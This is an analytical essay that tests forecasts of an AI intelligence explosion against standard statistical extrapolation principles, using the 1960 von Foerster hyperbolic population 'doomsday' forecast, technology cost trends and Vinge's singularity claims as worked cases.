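# Judging Forecasts of an Intelligence Explosion by the Standards of Statistical Extrapolation

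## Intelligence explosions and the ordinary standards of extrapolation

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI systems, and progress speeds up so much that years of it take months. Nobody has data from such a period, so forecasts of when it might begin rely on earlier data, such as the speed of computers, the size of the human population or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Extrapolation means fitting a relation to such data and using it to estimate values outside the observed range. Researchers on forecasting have spent decades finding out when this works and how badly it can fail. Some forecasters of an explosion extrapolate up to a date and then hold that nothing beyond that date can be extrapolated. Whether these two positions are consistent depends on what an extrapolation is normally expected to do.

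### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

Discussions of an intelligence explosion usually start with the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Because he gave the forecast only as more probable than not, its failure is weak evidence against him as a forecaster. It hardly affects his conditional argument that if such a machine exists, an explosion follows.

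The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with the first machine more intelligent than any human and takes the gap between it and its maker as the unit of progress. That machine builds another at least one unit better, which builds another, until the series reaches a machine as far above the brightest human as the brightest human is above a mouse. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. To illustrate diminishing returns, Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations,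 these gains compound to only about 21%, so there is no explosion.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent restatement, splits Good's loop into three: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI improving chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and the production loop the longest, because it requires building factories. The speed of an explosion would therefore depend on which loop drove it.

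*Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) defines extrapolation as the use of methods that rely solely on the past values of the series in question. Good's argument is not an extrapolation in this sense, because it is a claim about a mechanism and uses no past values. It also does not give a date for an intelligence explosion, so any such date has to come from another source.

Part of the confusion arises because people often call Good's event the singularity but use the same word for other things. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the usage into three schools. One holds Good's view, that there is a feedback loop. Another, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology follows smooth accelerating curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The third, which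 goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can work out the moves of a mind cleverer than their own, so nobody can forecast the future beyond the arrival of such minds.

Yudkowsky observed that the moderate versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions conflict. A forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge held that no such description is possible, and Good's account implies that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law. The claims also require different evidence. The claim that a trend is accelerating is an extrapolation and should be judged as one. Past data are evidence about a feedback loop only to the extent that part of the loop has already been running.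 The claim that prediction has a limit concerns what forecasters can know, and it is hard to see what measurements would confirm it.

Chalmers also mentions a strict mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity at a finite date. A very simple growth rule produces this result.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. For example, a quantity might start at 1 and take 8 years to double, then 4, 2, 1, half a year and so on. At the end of each doubling, the time left until year 16 equals the length of the doubling just finished, and the next doubling uses up half of it. The total time therefore approaches 16 years without passing it, however many doublings there are. The following comparison shows this quantity beside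 an exponential that also doubles in its first 8 years.

| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 16 | no finite value | 4 |

A smooth curve through the hyperbolic column has the formula x = 16/(16 − t), where t is the year. Its mathematical singularity, or blow-up date, is year 16. An exponential grows at a constant percentage rate (dx/dt = kx, where k is the rate). The hyperbola's percentage growth rate is proportional to the size already reached (dx/dt = x²/16), so when the quantity doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. A feedback loop can produce either kind of growth; compound interest, for example, is a feedback loop that produces exponential growth.

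Chalmers quotes a version of the argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems are the designers, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time to the next one, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics prevent the series from continuing indefinitely, and the same is true for any real quantity. Anyone who fits a hyperbola therefore knows in advance that the fit must fail before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. The curve doesn't show how far growth will follow it before then.

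The blow-up date is also sensitive to small changes in how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes 8 years and each later one takes a fraction q as long as the one before, the blow-up comes after 8/(1 − q) years. That is 16 years if q is 0.5, 20 if it is 0.6, 80 if it is 0.9 and 160 if it is 0.95. If q is 1, growth is exponential and there is no blow-up. Data too noisy to distinguish a q of 0.9 from a q of 1 are therefore compatible with a blow-up in 80 years and with none at all.

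### Six things to ask of an extrapolation

Forecasting researchers have compiled about 140 principles, which Green, Graefe and Armstrong compare to an airliner's safety checklist. Six requirements cover most of what matters for a long-range technology forecast, though their selection and wording are unofficial. Most of the evidence comes from *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of extrapolation research.

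1. A measure fixed in advance. The number of poor people in the United States, in Armstrong's example, was rising on an income measure and falling on a consumption measure. Intelligence is a worse case. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He would keep to measures that match intuition, which is reasonable in philosophy and not much help to somebody plotting points.

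2. A comparison of rival functional forms, meaning the families of curves (exponential, hyperbolic and so on) from which the forecaster picks before fitting any numbers. Armstrong's default is the simple form. Of 32 studies that set more complex methods against exponential smoothing, a weighted average that favours recent data, 18 found no gain from complexity, nine found the simpler method more accurate and only five favoured the complex one. He is harder still on acceleration: in eight studies, a term for it improved accuracy once and harmed it five times. But he also points out that none of the eight looked at situations where one would expect acceleration to help. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on an accelerating curve, and a poor reason to rule one out.

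3. An out-of-sample test. The forecaster fits the method to the earlier part of the record, forecasts the later part and counts the errors. Tashman (2000) found that researchers had never formally analysed how to set up such tests, which made their studies hard to replicate, and wrote guidelines for them. There is dissent: Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to their use for choosing between models, a job for which he thinks procedures that use the full sample are simpler and more compelling. His objection leaves the test's other use alone. Someone about to rely on a forecast wants to know how large its errors tend to be.

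4. A prediction interval that widens with distance. This is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, and forecasters habitually make it too narrow, because they judge their future errors by how well the curve fits the past. In one study that Armstrong describes, of telephone sales in three Michigan cities, intervals computed that way should have caught 95% of the later values and caught 81%. Intervals built from the errors of earlier forecasts caught 95%.

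5. A reason to expect the process to persist. Whether a trend will bend is in Armstrong's view a question for people who know the subject, and statistics will not answer it. His example is the price of American petrol, which was climbing steeply in 1981. Pure extrapolation would have sent it on upwards. Economists, however, had reason to think that the oil producers' collusion behind the rise would not last, and a forecast that brought the price back to its long-run path by 1987 would have done well until 1997. Armstrong worked this out after the event, though he could cite the economist Julian Simon, who had forecast falling resource prices in 1981.

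6. An outcome that would count against the forecast, stated before it can happen. Armstrong has no separate principle for this, but an out-of-sample test makes no sense without it. "Sooner or later" passes every test because no test applies to it.

### Cost trends in 53 technologies

For an example free of any quarrel about AI, take the cost of making things. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the observation that the unit costs of many technologies fall exponentially, as in Moore's law, though at very different rates. Instead of drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the cost, they treated it as a random walk with drift:

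y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year), and n is a random shock. In a random walk, each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a shock persists instead of disappearing the next year, as it would if costs scattered around a fixed line. Uncertainty therefore grows with time, even for a forecaster who knows the drift exactly.

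Farmer and Lafond gathered 66 cost series, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For every feasible starting year, they took the six most recent annual costs known at that point, used the average of the five yearly changes as the drift, and extended it to every horizon up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

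If the model is right, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m observed yearly changes, is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and no amount of data removes it. The term τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. With m = 5, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year, and four fifths of the squared error at that distance is due to the misjudged drift. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly would still be off by about four and a half times the one-year error.

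The actual errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula requires, but the simple model underestimated the squared errors by a factor of about two. Yearly cost changes were correlated, so a good year tended to follow a good year. With an allowance for this, the predictions matched the errors well across the whole range. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the allowance to produce this match, so that part of the test is not out of sample, but fitting a single number to more than 6,000 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the data were much thinner.

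They used each complete record to decide which series to drop, and the 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies would keep improving. The reported errors therefore come from extrapolating trends for technologies already known to have improved, and a real forecaster should expect somewhat larger errors.

Even so, Farmer and Lafond's forecasts meet most of the six demands. They predict cost per unit, they were tested out of sample, and their intervals widen at a rate that has been checked against experience. They are also definite enough to be discredited. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the 2030 price would equal or exceed the 2013 price at roughly 5%. They are weakest on why the trends persist. They hope for a causal theory one day and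 meanwhile rely on the historical record, in which long-run trends mostly held despite several clear breaks. They also found that the faster a technology improves, the noisier its costs. The steepest trends therefore need the widest intervals, which is unwelcome for anyone forecasting AI.

### Which parameters, and which curve

The error formula accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters, its drift and noise, which the forecaster has to estimate from a short record. It does not account for the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong kind of model. Farmer and Lafond say their series were too short to tell whether their own model was well specified. They also cite studies in which computers improve faster than exponentially over long spans, so Moore's law may be only an approximation that holds for 50 years or less.

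Uncertainty about the curve is much harder to put a number on, because any finite set of data fits many curves. In the pure case this is a piece of algebra. Take a curve that passes through all the observations, made at times t₁ to tₙ, and add to it any multiple of the product (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ). The product is zero at every observed time, so the new curve fits exactly as well as the old one, and by choosing the multiple one can give it any value one likes next year. Nobody forecasts with such contrivances, but respectable curves have the same trouble in a milder form. Suppose that someone had watched the hyperbola of the earlier example only from year 0 to year 4, while it rose from 1 to 1.33. An exponential through the same end points stays within 2% of it the whole way. So does a logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that starts almost exponentially and levels off, with its ceiling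 set at 4. By year 15 the hyperbola stands at 16, the exponential at 2.9 and the logistic at 2.4. With a measurement error of a few per cent, the first four years could not have separated them. (The S-curve objection to Kurzweil's accelerating milestones is an argument of this type.)

More data help a forecaster choose between curves only if they cover the range where the curves diverge. Until then, a longer record narrows the interval around each curve but not the gap between the curves, so the forecaster may grow more confident without being more likely to be right. An out-of-sample test offers some protection because it includes the errors a wrong curve produced in the past, though it cannot include errors that have yet to occur.

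A comparison of curves has to include some that would give different answers to the question at hand. For an intelligence explosion, that means at least one curve with a blow-up date and one without. Different formulas can still give similar forecasts. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared Moore's law, in which cost falls with time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is to be expected where production grows exponentially, as it roughly does for many technologies, because both laws then predict nearly the same costs.

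### The dispute over continuity

Those who want to hold forecasts of an intelligence explosion to these standards can point to the dates in them. A forecaster who names a date has usually derived it from a series of past measurements, and that is extrapolation, whatever the forecaster calls it. It is then fair to examine the measure, the choice of curve, the record of earlier forecasts and the width of the interval, as it would be for a forecast of solar panel prices. If anything, forecasts of an explosion call for more care, because they rely on accelerating curves, with which forecasters have done worst.

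The other side answers that all these tests depend on a continuity that the forecasters deny. People did the research behind all 53 cost records. If machines take it over, that would be a regime change, in which a new process generates the data and relations fitted under the old one may no longer hold. Small errors in the past would then be weak evidence that future errors will be small. The forecasting literature partly supports this view. Armstrong warns that pure extrapolation "is dangerous when there is much change", and he ranks historical data last of four sources for forecasting the effects of large changes, behind analogous situations, laboratory experiments and field experiments. Farmer and Lafond's technologies went through breaks in trend without ruining the forecasts, but a sample can only show the kinds of break that it contains. Vinge goes further and claims that extrapolation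 stops at superhuman intelligence, and the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over which past cases count is largely about what to use instead of a trend.

But an appeal to regime change excuses only part of such a forecast. It may excuse the forecaster from describing what happens after machines take over the research. The years before the takeover, and the trend used to date it, still belong to the old regime, so the ordinary standards of extrapolation apply to them. The claim that the regime will change at that point on the curve, rather than twenty years later or never, is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence.

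## The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

The earliest of these forecasts is about world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They did not mention AI, but many arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on the same growth law, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The date has passed, so their forecast can be compared with what happened.

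### The data and the equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. In the simplest version the growth rate falls steadily as numbers rise, which produces a logistic curve, and such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. Individuals who communicate can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might be a more capable one, in which case the growth rate would rise with numbers. They made the rate proportional to N^(1/k), which leads to

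N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, K and k are constants, and t₀ is the blow-up date, which they called "doomsday".

To fit the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, out of encyclopaedias, almanacs and the publications of the League of Nations and the United Nations. They threw out figures that looked like copies of one another. (According to a note, they also left 1958 itself out of the calculations.) The method of least squares then gave these values:

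- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, this is almost the simple hyperbola x = 16/(16 − t) with different numbers, and each doubling uses up about half of the time left. (The paper has 0.445 for this fraction, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the alumni article UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020) points out. A fit would land on his birthday by chance about once in 365 times, so he may have adjusted the result to match. Such an adjustment would make no statistical difference, because the estimate's margin of 5.5 years either way covers some 4,000 days.

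They did not report fitting a logistic curve to the same 24 estimates, so readers could not see how well a curve with a ceiling would have fit. The omission was partly excusable, because earlier researchers had predicted one ceiling after another for the human population, and it had passed each of them without a pause, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts.

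### The formula against the record

In 2020, 6.87 years were left until the blow-up date. Raising 6.87 to the power 0.99 gives 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives the formula's figure for that year, 26.6 billion people. The table repeats this calculation for other years and adds the growth rate that the formula requires, which is k divided by the years remaining. The recorded figures for 1960 and 2000 are rounded United Nations estimates. The 2005 figure comes from Dahl's *Population Equation* (2005), the 2020 figure from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto's *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025), and the 2024 figure from IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

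| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2005 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

The forecast looked good for about thirty years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was closer than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell behind it only around 1993. The real population had been larger than the formula's until then, so the two matched closely in the early 1990s because their curves were crossing. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the population ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994, a small disagreement given how rough the counts are.

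The growth rate had departed from the forecast much earlier. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, as IBTimes UK reports. The formula required only about 1.6% then, so the population was growing faster than the curve, but the formula also required the rate to keep rising, and it fell instead. Hyperbolic growth thus ended three years after publication. Between 2020 and 2023 the world added about 75 million people a year, slightly under 1%. The total took another thirty years after the peak to drop below the curve, partly because it had started above it, so anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the forecast was doing well.

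The growth rate fell because people in one country after another had fewer children. Before that, better medicine, sanitation and food supply had raised it by keeping more children alive. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* finds that war, poverty and disease seem not to have slowed global growth at all, and that only the spreading decline in fertility has begun to slow it. Von Foerster and colleagues could not have seen this in their data, because they had combined births and deaths into a single net rate. Falling death rates can raise the growth rate only so far, since deaths cannot fall below zero.

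### Why the stated error was too small

A margin of error of 5.5 years is remarkably small for a forecast 66 years ahead. Von Foerster and colleagues did not say what kind of interval this was, though they also claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. Adding the full 5.5 years to the date, with the other constants unchanged, lowers the curve's population figure for 2020 to 14.8 billion, still nearly twice the real population.

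The estimated error of 5.5 years was too small because it covered uncertainty in the constants but not in the choice of curve. Every curve considered in the fit was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on some date, so the calculation gave no weight to the possibility that the population never would. The estimate holds only if the growth law was right and would stay right, and the second condition was much more doubtful than the first.

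They also believed that they were hardly extrapolating, because doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in calendar years, but doublings are a more natural unit for a growth curve, and the two thousand years of data covered fewer than five. The formula predicts more than three further doublings between 1958 and 2020, and infinitely many between 2020 and doomsday.

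The 1960 paper's closest thing to an out-of-sample test was its claim that past rulers, given the curve and the population figures of their day, could have predicted doomsday: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the paper measured these errors against its own predicted date, which was still in the future, so the comparison shows only that successive estimates would have converged. Much of the improvement also came from the date getting closer. The error was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon and for the 1960 forecast itself.

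For fun, they also ran the curve backwards and found that it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. This was a fair explanation, and by giving it they conceded that the curve holds only over a limited range.

### What the authors meant by the date

According to the subtitle of the 1960 article, the population will approach infinity on the doomsday date if it keeps growing as it has for two millennia. Demographers call such a conditional calculation a projection, whereas a forecast also claims that the condition will hold. Von Foerster and colleagues returned to this distinction in a 1962 letter to *Science* with both words in its title. As a projection, their date could not be proved wrong, because it did not predict that this growth would continue.

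The article was less careful. It claimed to predict doomsday, and it concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. The danger it described was that people would be "squeezed to death". On its formula, there would be one person for every square metre of land about eleven hours before the end. The prediction about food has held up rather well, and Dahl credits human resourcefulness with having so far disproved the predictions of mass starvation.

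"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used its joke to argue for population control. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, as IBTimes UK notes, but death rates have also fallen and the population is still growing.

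Readers disagreed about how seriously to take the article. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* referred to its "earnest and scholarly equations". In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from readers, including Robertson, Bond and colleagues (*Doomsday*, 1961), together with a reply. Later that year, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that his profession had taken the article as a joke, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* (2026). Other critics objected that the equation ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. The dispute went on for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists contributions up to 1990, including his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987.

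Much of the disagreement was about method. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, and their opponents thought this ignored people's ability to cooperate and enlarge their resources. The demographers were right about which variable would matter, but for two decades many of them predicted the total less accurately than the engineers did. Their method also relies on fertility, which the demographer Peter McDonald, cited by IBTimes UK, considers hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

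Von Foerster had performed magic in his youth, and Umpleby recalls in the UIAA article that he liked to lead an audience in one direction and then surprise it with a different conclusion. The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports that the historian Alan MacEachern similarly reads von Foerster's article as a showman's way of drawing attention to a serious problem. This seems right, because the exact day was a joke but the fit and the plea for smaller families were genuine.

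### Kremer's explanation of the fit

A curve that fits two thousand years of history to within 7% needs an explanation, even if it later fails. The economist Michael Kremer offered one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more ideas. Everyone benefits from them, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population.

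Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence level. Let output be A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1 because land is limited. Income per person is then A·N^(α−1), which stays at subsistence only if N grows at 1/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. Since the growth rate of A is proportional to N, the growth rate of N is too, and N follows a hyperbola.

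He tested the model on population estimates going back a million years and found that for most of that time the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By about 1500 the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and the smallest had the least, as the model predicts. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were so few regions and they also differed in their crops and animals.

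Kremer's model also shows how hyperbolic growth can end. The growth depends on better technology leading to more people. If richer families choose to have fewer children, as he allowed in a fuller version of the model, technology raises incomes instead and the loop breaks. Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes the slowdown of the 1960s in these terms, calling 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

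Other mechanisms lead to the same equation as Kremer's, so the good fit does not show that he was right. Von Foerster and colleagues derived it from coalitions. Bellina and colleagues derive it from the number of possible pairs of people, N(N − 1)/2, arguing that reproduction takes two. That is hard to believe, because a couple does not have more children when the world's population is larger. The three mechanisms cannot be told apart using population data alone, but they differ in what would end the growth, which matters more to a forecaster than the fit.

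### Later fits and their dates

Others have since fitted curves of the same kind. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) analysed world population together with economic and financial series, and found them compatible with a common blow-up in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their figures, and took this as a sign that the world had entered a transition to a new regime, in which the real curve bends away before reaching infinity.

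*Global population*, which uses data up to 2023, finds that even in the past, growth changed course at several points, including the fall of the Roman Empire. A single hyperbola drawn through two millennia smooths over these changes.

Bellina and colleagues refitted the population hyperbola to the years 1000 to 2020. They also fitted hyperbolas to macroevolution, the history of life and civilisation, using two lists of turning points. One has 27 events, from the first stars to the internet, and the other has 20, from the origin of life to the end of the Cold War. They treated the inverse of the gap between successive events as a rate of development. Earlier analysts had found that this rate goes to infinity in 2029 on one list and in 2027 on the other, but the refits gave quite different results.

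| Fit | Data | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, years 0 to 1958 | 2027 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic series | 2052 ± 10 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 events | 2058 ± 17.8 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 20 events | 2016 ± 2.9 |

The date for the 20 events had already passed when they published it. They conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate, mainly because of statistical error. For the lists of events, they made each curve pass through one late observation, so the date is sensitive to that observation. For the 27 events, it was a gap of 45 years after 1970. If the gap had been 40 years, the curve would have reached infinity about ten years earlier, even though the list covers ten billion years.

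Statistical error cannot be the main problem with the population forecast, because the later paper puts it at only 0.6 years. Even this looks too small, since the growth constant is known only to within about 3%, and 3% of the 64 years between 2020 and 2084 is nearly two years. The date moved by 57 years, ten times the error stated in 1960, because the later paper used newer data, began in the year 1000 and required the curve to match the population of 2020. The new curve also fails to describe current growth. For a population of 8 billion, it implies about 120 million additional people a year, which the paper treats as consistent with the actual 75 million. The curve reaches infinity in 2084, which is coincidentally the year the United Nations expects the population to peak, at 10.3 billion.

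Bellina and colleagues add that a model that moves in steps never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite amount. In their stepwise model, the next two events on the longer list fall in 2045 and 2065, one before the blow-up date and one after. Using steps removes the infinity but doesn't make the model more believable. In the yearly version of their population equation, a year of 100% growth would be followed by years of 200%, 600%, 4,200% and 180,600% growth.

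### Two ways to read a blow-up date

The failed 1960 forecast is a good reason to distrust a narrow interval around any blow-up date, but a much weaker reason to doubt that growth can accelerate for a long time. The precedent is discouraging because von Foerster and colleagues had advantages that few forecasters of an intelligence explosion can match: a countable quantity, two thousand years of estimates, a close fit and a mechanism similar to the one Kremer later defended. Yet the growth rate turned down three years later. Still, one case cannot prove that blow-up dates are worthless, and this one failed for a reason peculiar to people. Software has no birth rate, so a model in which software improves software will have to fail in some other way, if it fails. The hyperbola was also a useful forecast of total population for three decades.

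A more modest view is that the date marks when a model has to stop applying. Bellina and colleagues discuss this view and a bolder one, that the date signals a great transformation. They are sceptical of both, and dismiss it as coincidence that one blow-up date fitted to economic output, 2005, was close to the financial crisis of 2008. The modest view is correct for any hyperbola, so this model had to be wrong by November 2026 at the latest. The biological limit comes slightly earlier. If every woman and girl alive had one child a year and nobody died, the population would grow by about half each year, and the formula requires faster growth than that by the end of 2024.

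Both limits came far too late to be useful. Growth stopped accelerating 63 years before the blow-up date, and the population fell below the curve 33 years before it. This did not weaken the case for smaller families, which required only that the trend end at some point.

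## Vinge's claim that extrapolation stops at superhuman intelligence

The population hyperbola had to fail by November 2026 because no population can become infinite. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, held that extrapolation must stop when somebody creates an intelligence greater than human, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Yet he predicted dates for that event by extending a trend.

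### The wall and the dates

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the extract quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares the event to the centre of a black hole and predicts that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". As an example, he says that novelists who set a realistic story more than a century ahead have to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress slows enough for the world to stay intelligible.

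Vinge (1993) made the claim at greater length in *Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium. He wrote that science fiction writers who try to work out in detail what technology may do had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations reached it in the near future.

Vinge argued by comparison with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which is slow. People try things out in their heads and can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from animals. Once minds of that kind drove progress, it would go much faster and would include creating still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. This is Good's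 loop, to which Vinge added a claim about knowledge, that at this point "our old models must be discarded".

Vinge based his dates on the progress of computer hardware. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. All but the last depend on hardware, which had improved at a very steady rate for decades, so he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

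A range of 25 years is much more cautious than the 5.5-year margin on the population forecast. But the hardware trend could only give a date if one knew how much hardware a mind requires, and nobody did. At a 1992 workshop Vinge describes, a minority of the participants put the largest computers within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, puts the long-run improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the smaller gap would close after 17 years, in 2009, and the larger one after 57, in 2049. Vinge also expected many false starts with the software after the hardware was ready. His range therefore depends on the larger estimate being wrong.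 He more or less said so, since he thought the singularity might never come if that estimate were right.

The range has four years left to run, and nobody has yet shown a machine of the kind he meant.

Vinge's most extreme wording comes from a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions, in which he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". This could mean that people cannot imagine the minds concerned, that they cannot predict what those minds will choose to do, or that a regime change will make the old trends useless. Vinge tended not to distinguish between these meanings. In his 1980s fiction, which Stewart Brand quotes in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), the characters call the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". They add that the new models are beyond human intelligence, which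 is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### Minds nobody can imagine

Vinge distinguished a mind like ours that runs faster from one that is different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A different kind of mind might copy and merge parts of itself, and share thoughts much faster than speech allows. In a later talk, he said that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

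*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, compiled by the economist Robin Hanson in 1998, contains comments from thirteen of the 34 people he invited, together with Vinge's replies. Several of them objected to Vinge's comparison with animals. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People are capable of it, and their sciences of mind already cover a wide range of possible minds, so he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain a superior mind to them. Damien Sullivan compared people to general-purpose computers. A cleverer being would then differ from us as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, which is a much smaller difference than that between a computer and a wristwatch.

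Both objections concern what people could understand given enough time. A forecaster needs the answer before the event, so an explanation that takes a thousand years to follow would not help.

Hal Finney gave a better reply in the mailing-list debate that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects understand nothing about people, but they predict them in the limited sense that their inborn behaviour suits what people tend to do. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps it escape people who try to catch it. Cockroaches and lice live very well off people without understanding human society. People might likewise foresee a few coarse facts about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything those minds think about. The example also suggests where coarse prediction fails. The butterfly's rule works on people because they move like other large animals, but it gives no protection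 against insecticide.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his contribution to Hanson's collection that people may be unable to grasp what it is like to live in some future world and still make useful predictions about how its inhabitants behave. Anyone who extrapolates a number relies on this. The engineers who forecast the population of 1990, for example, did not have to picture life in that year.

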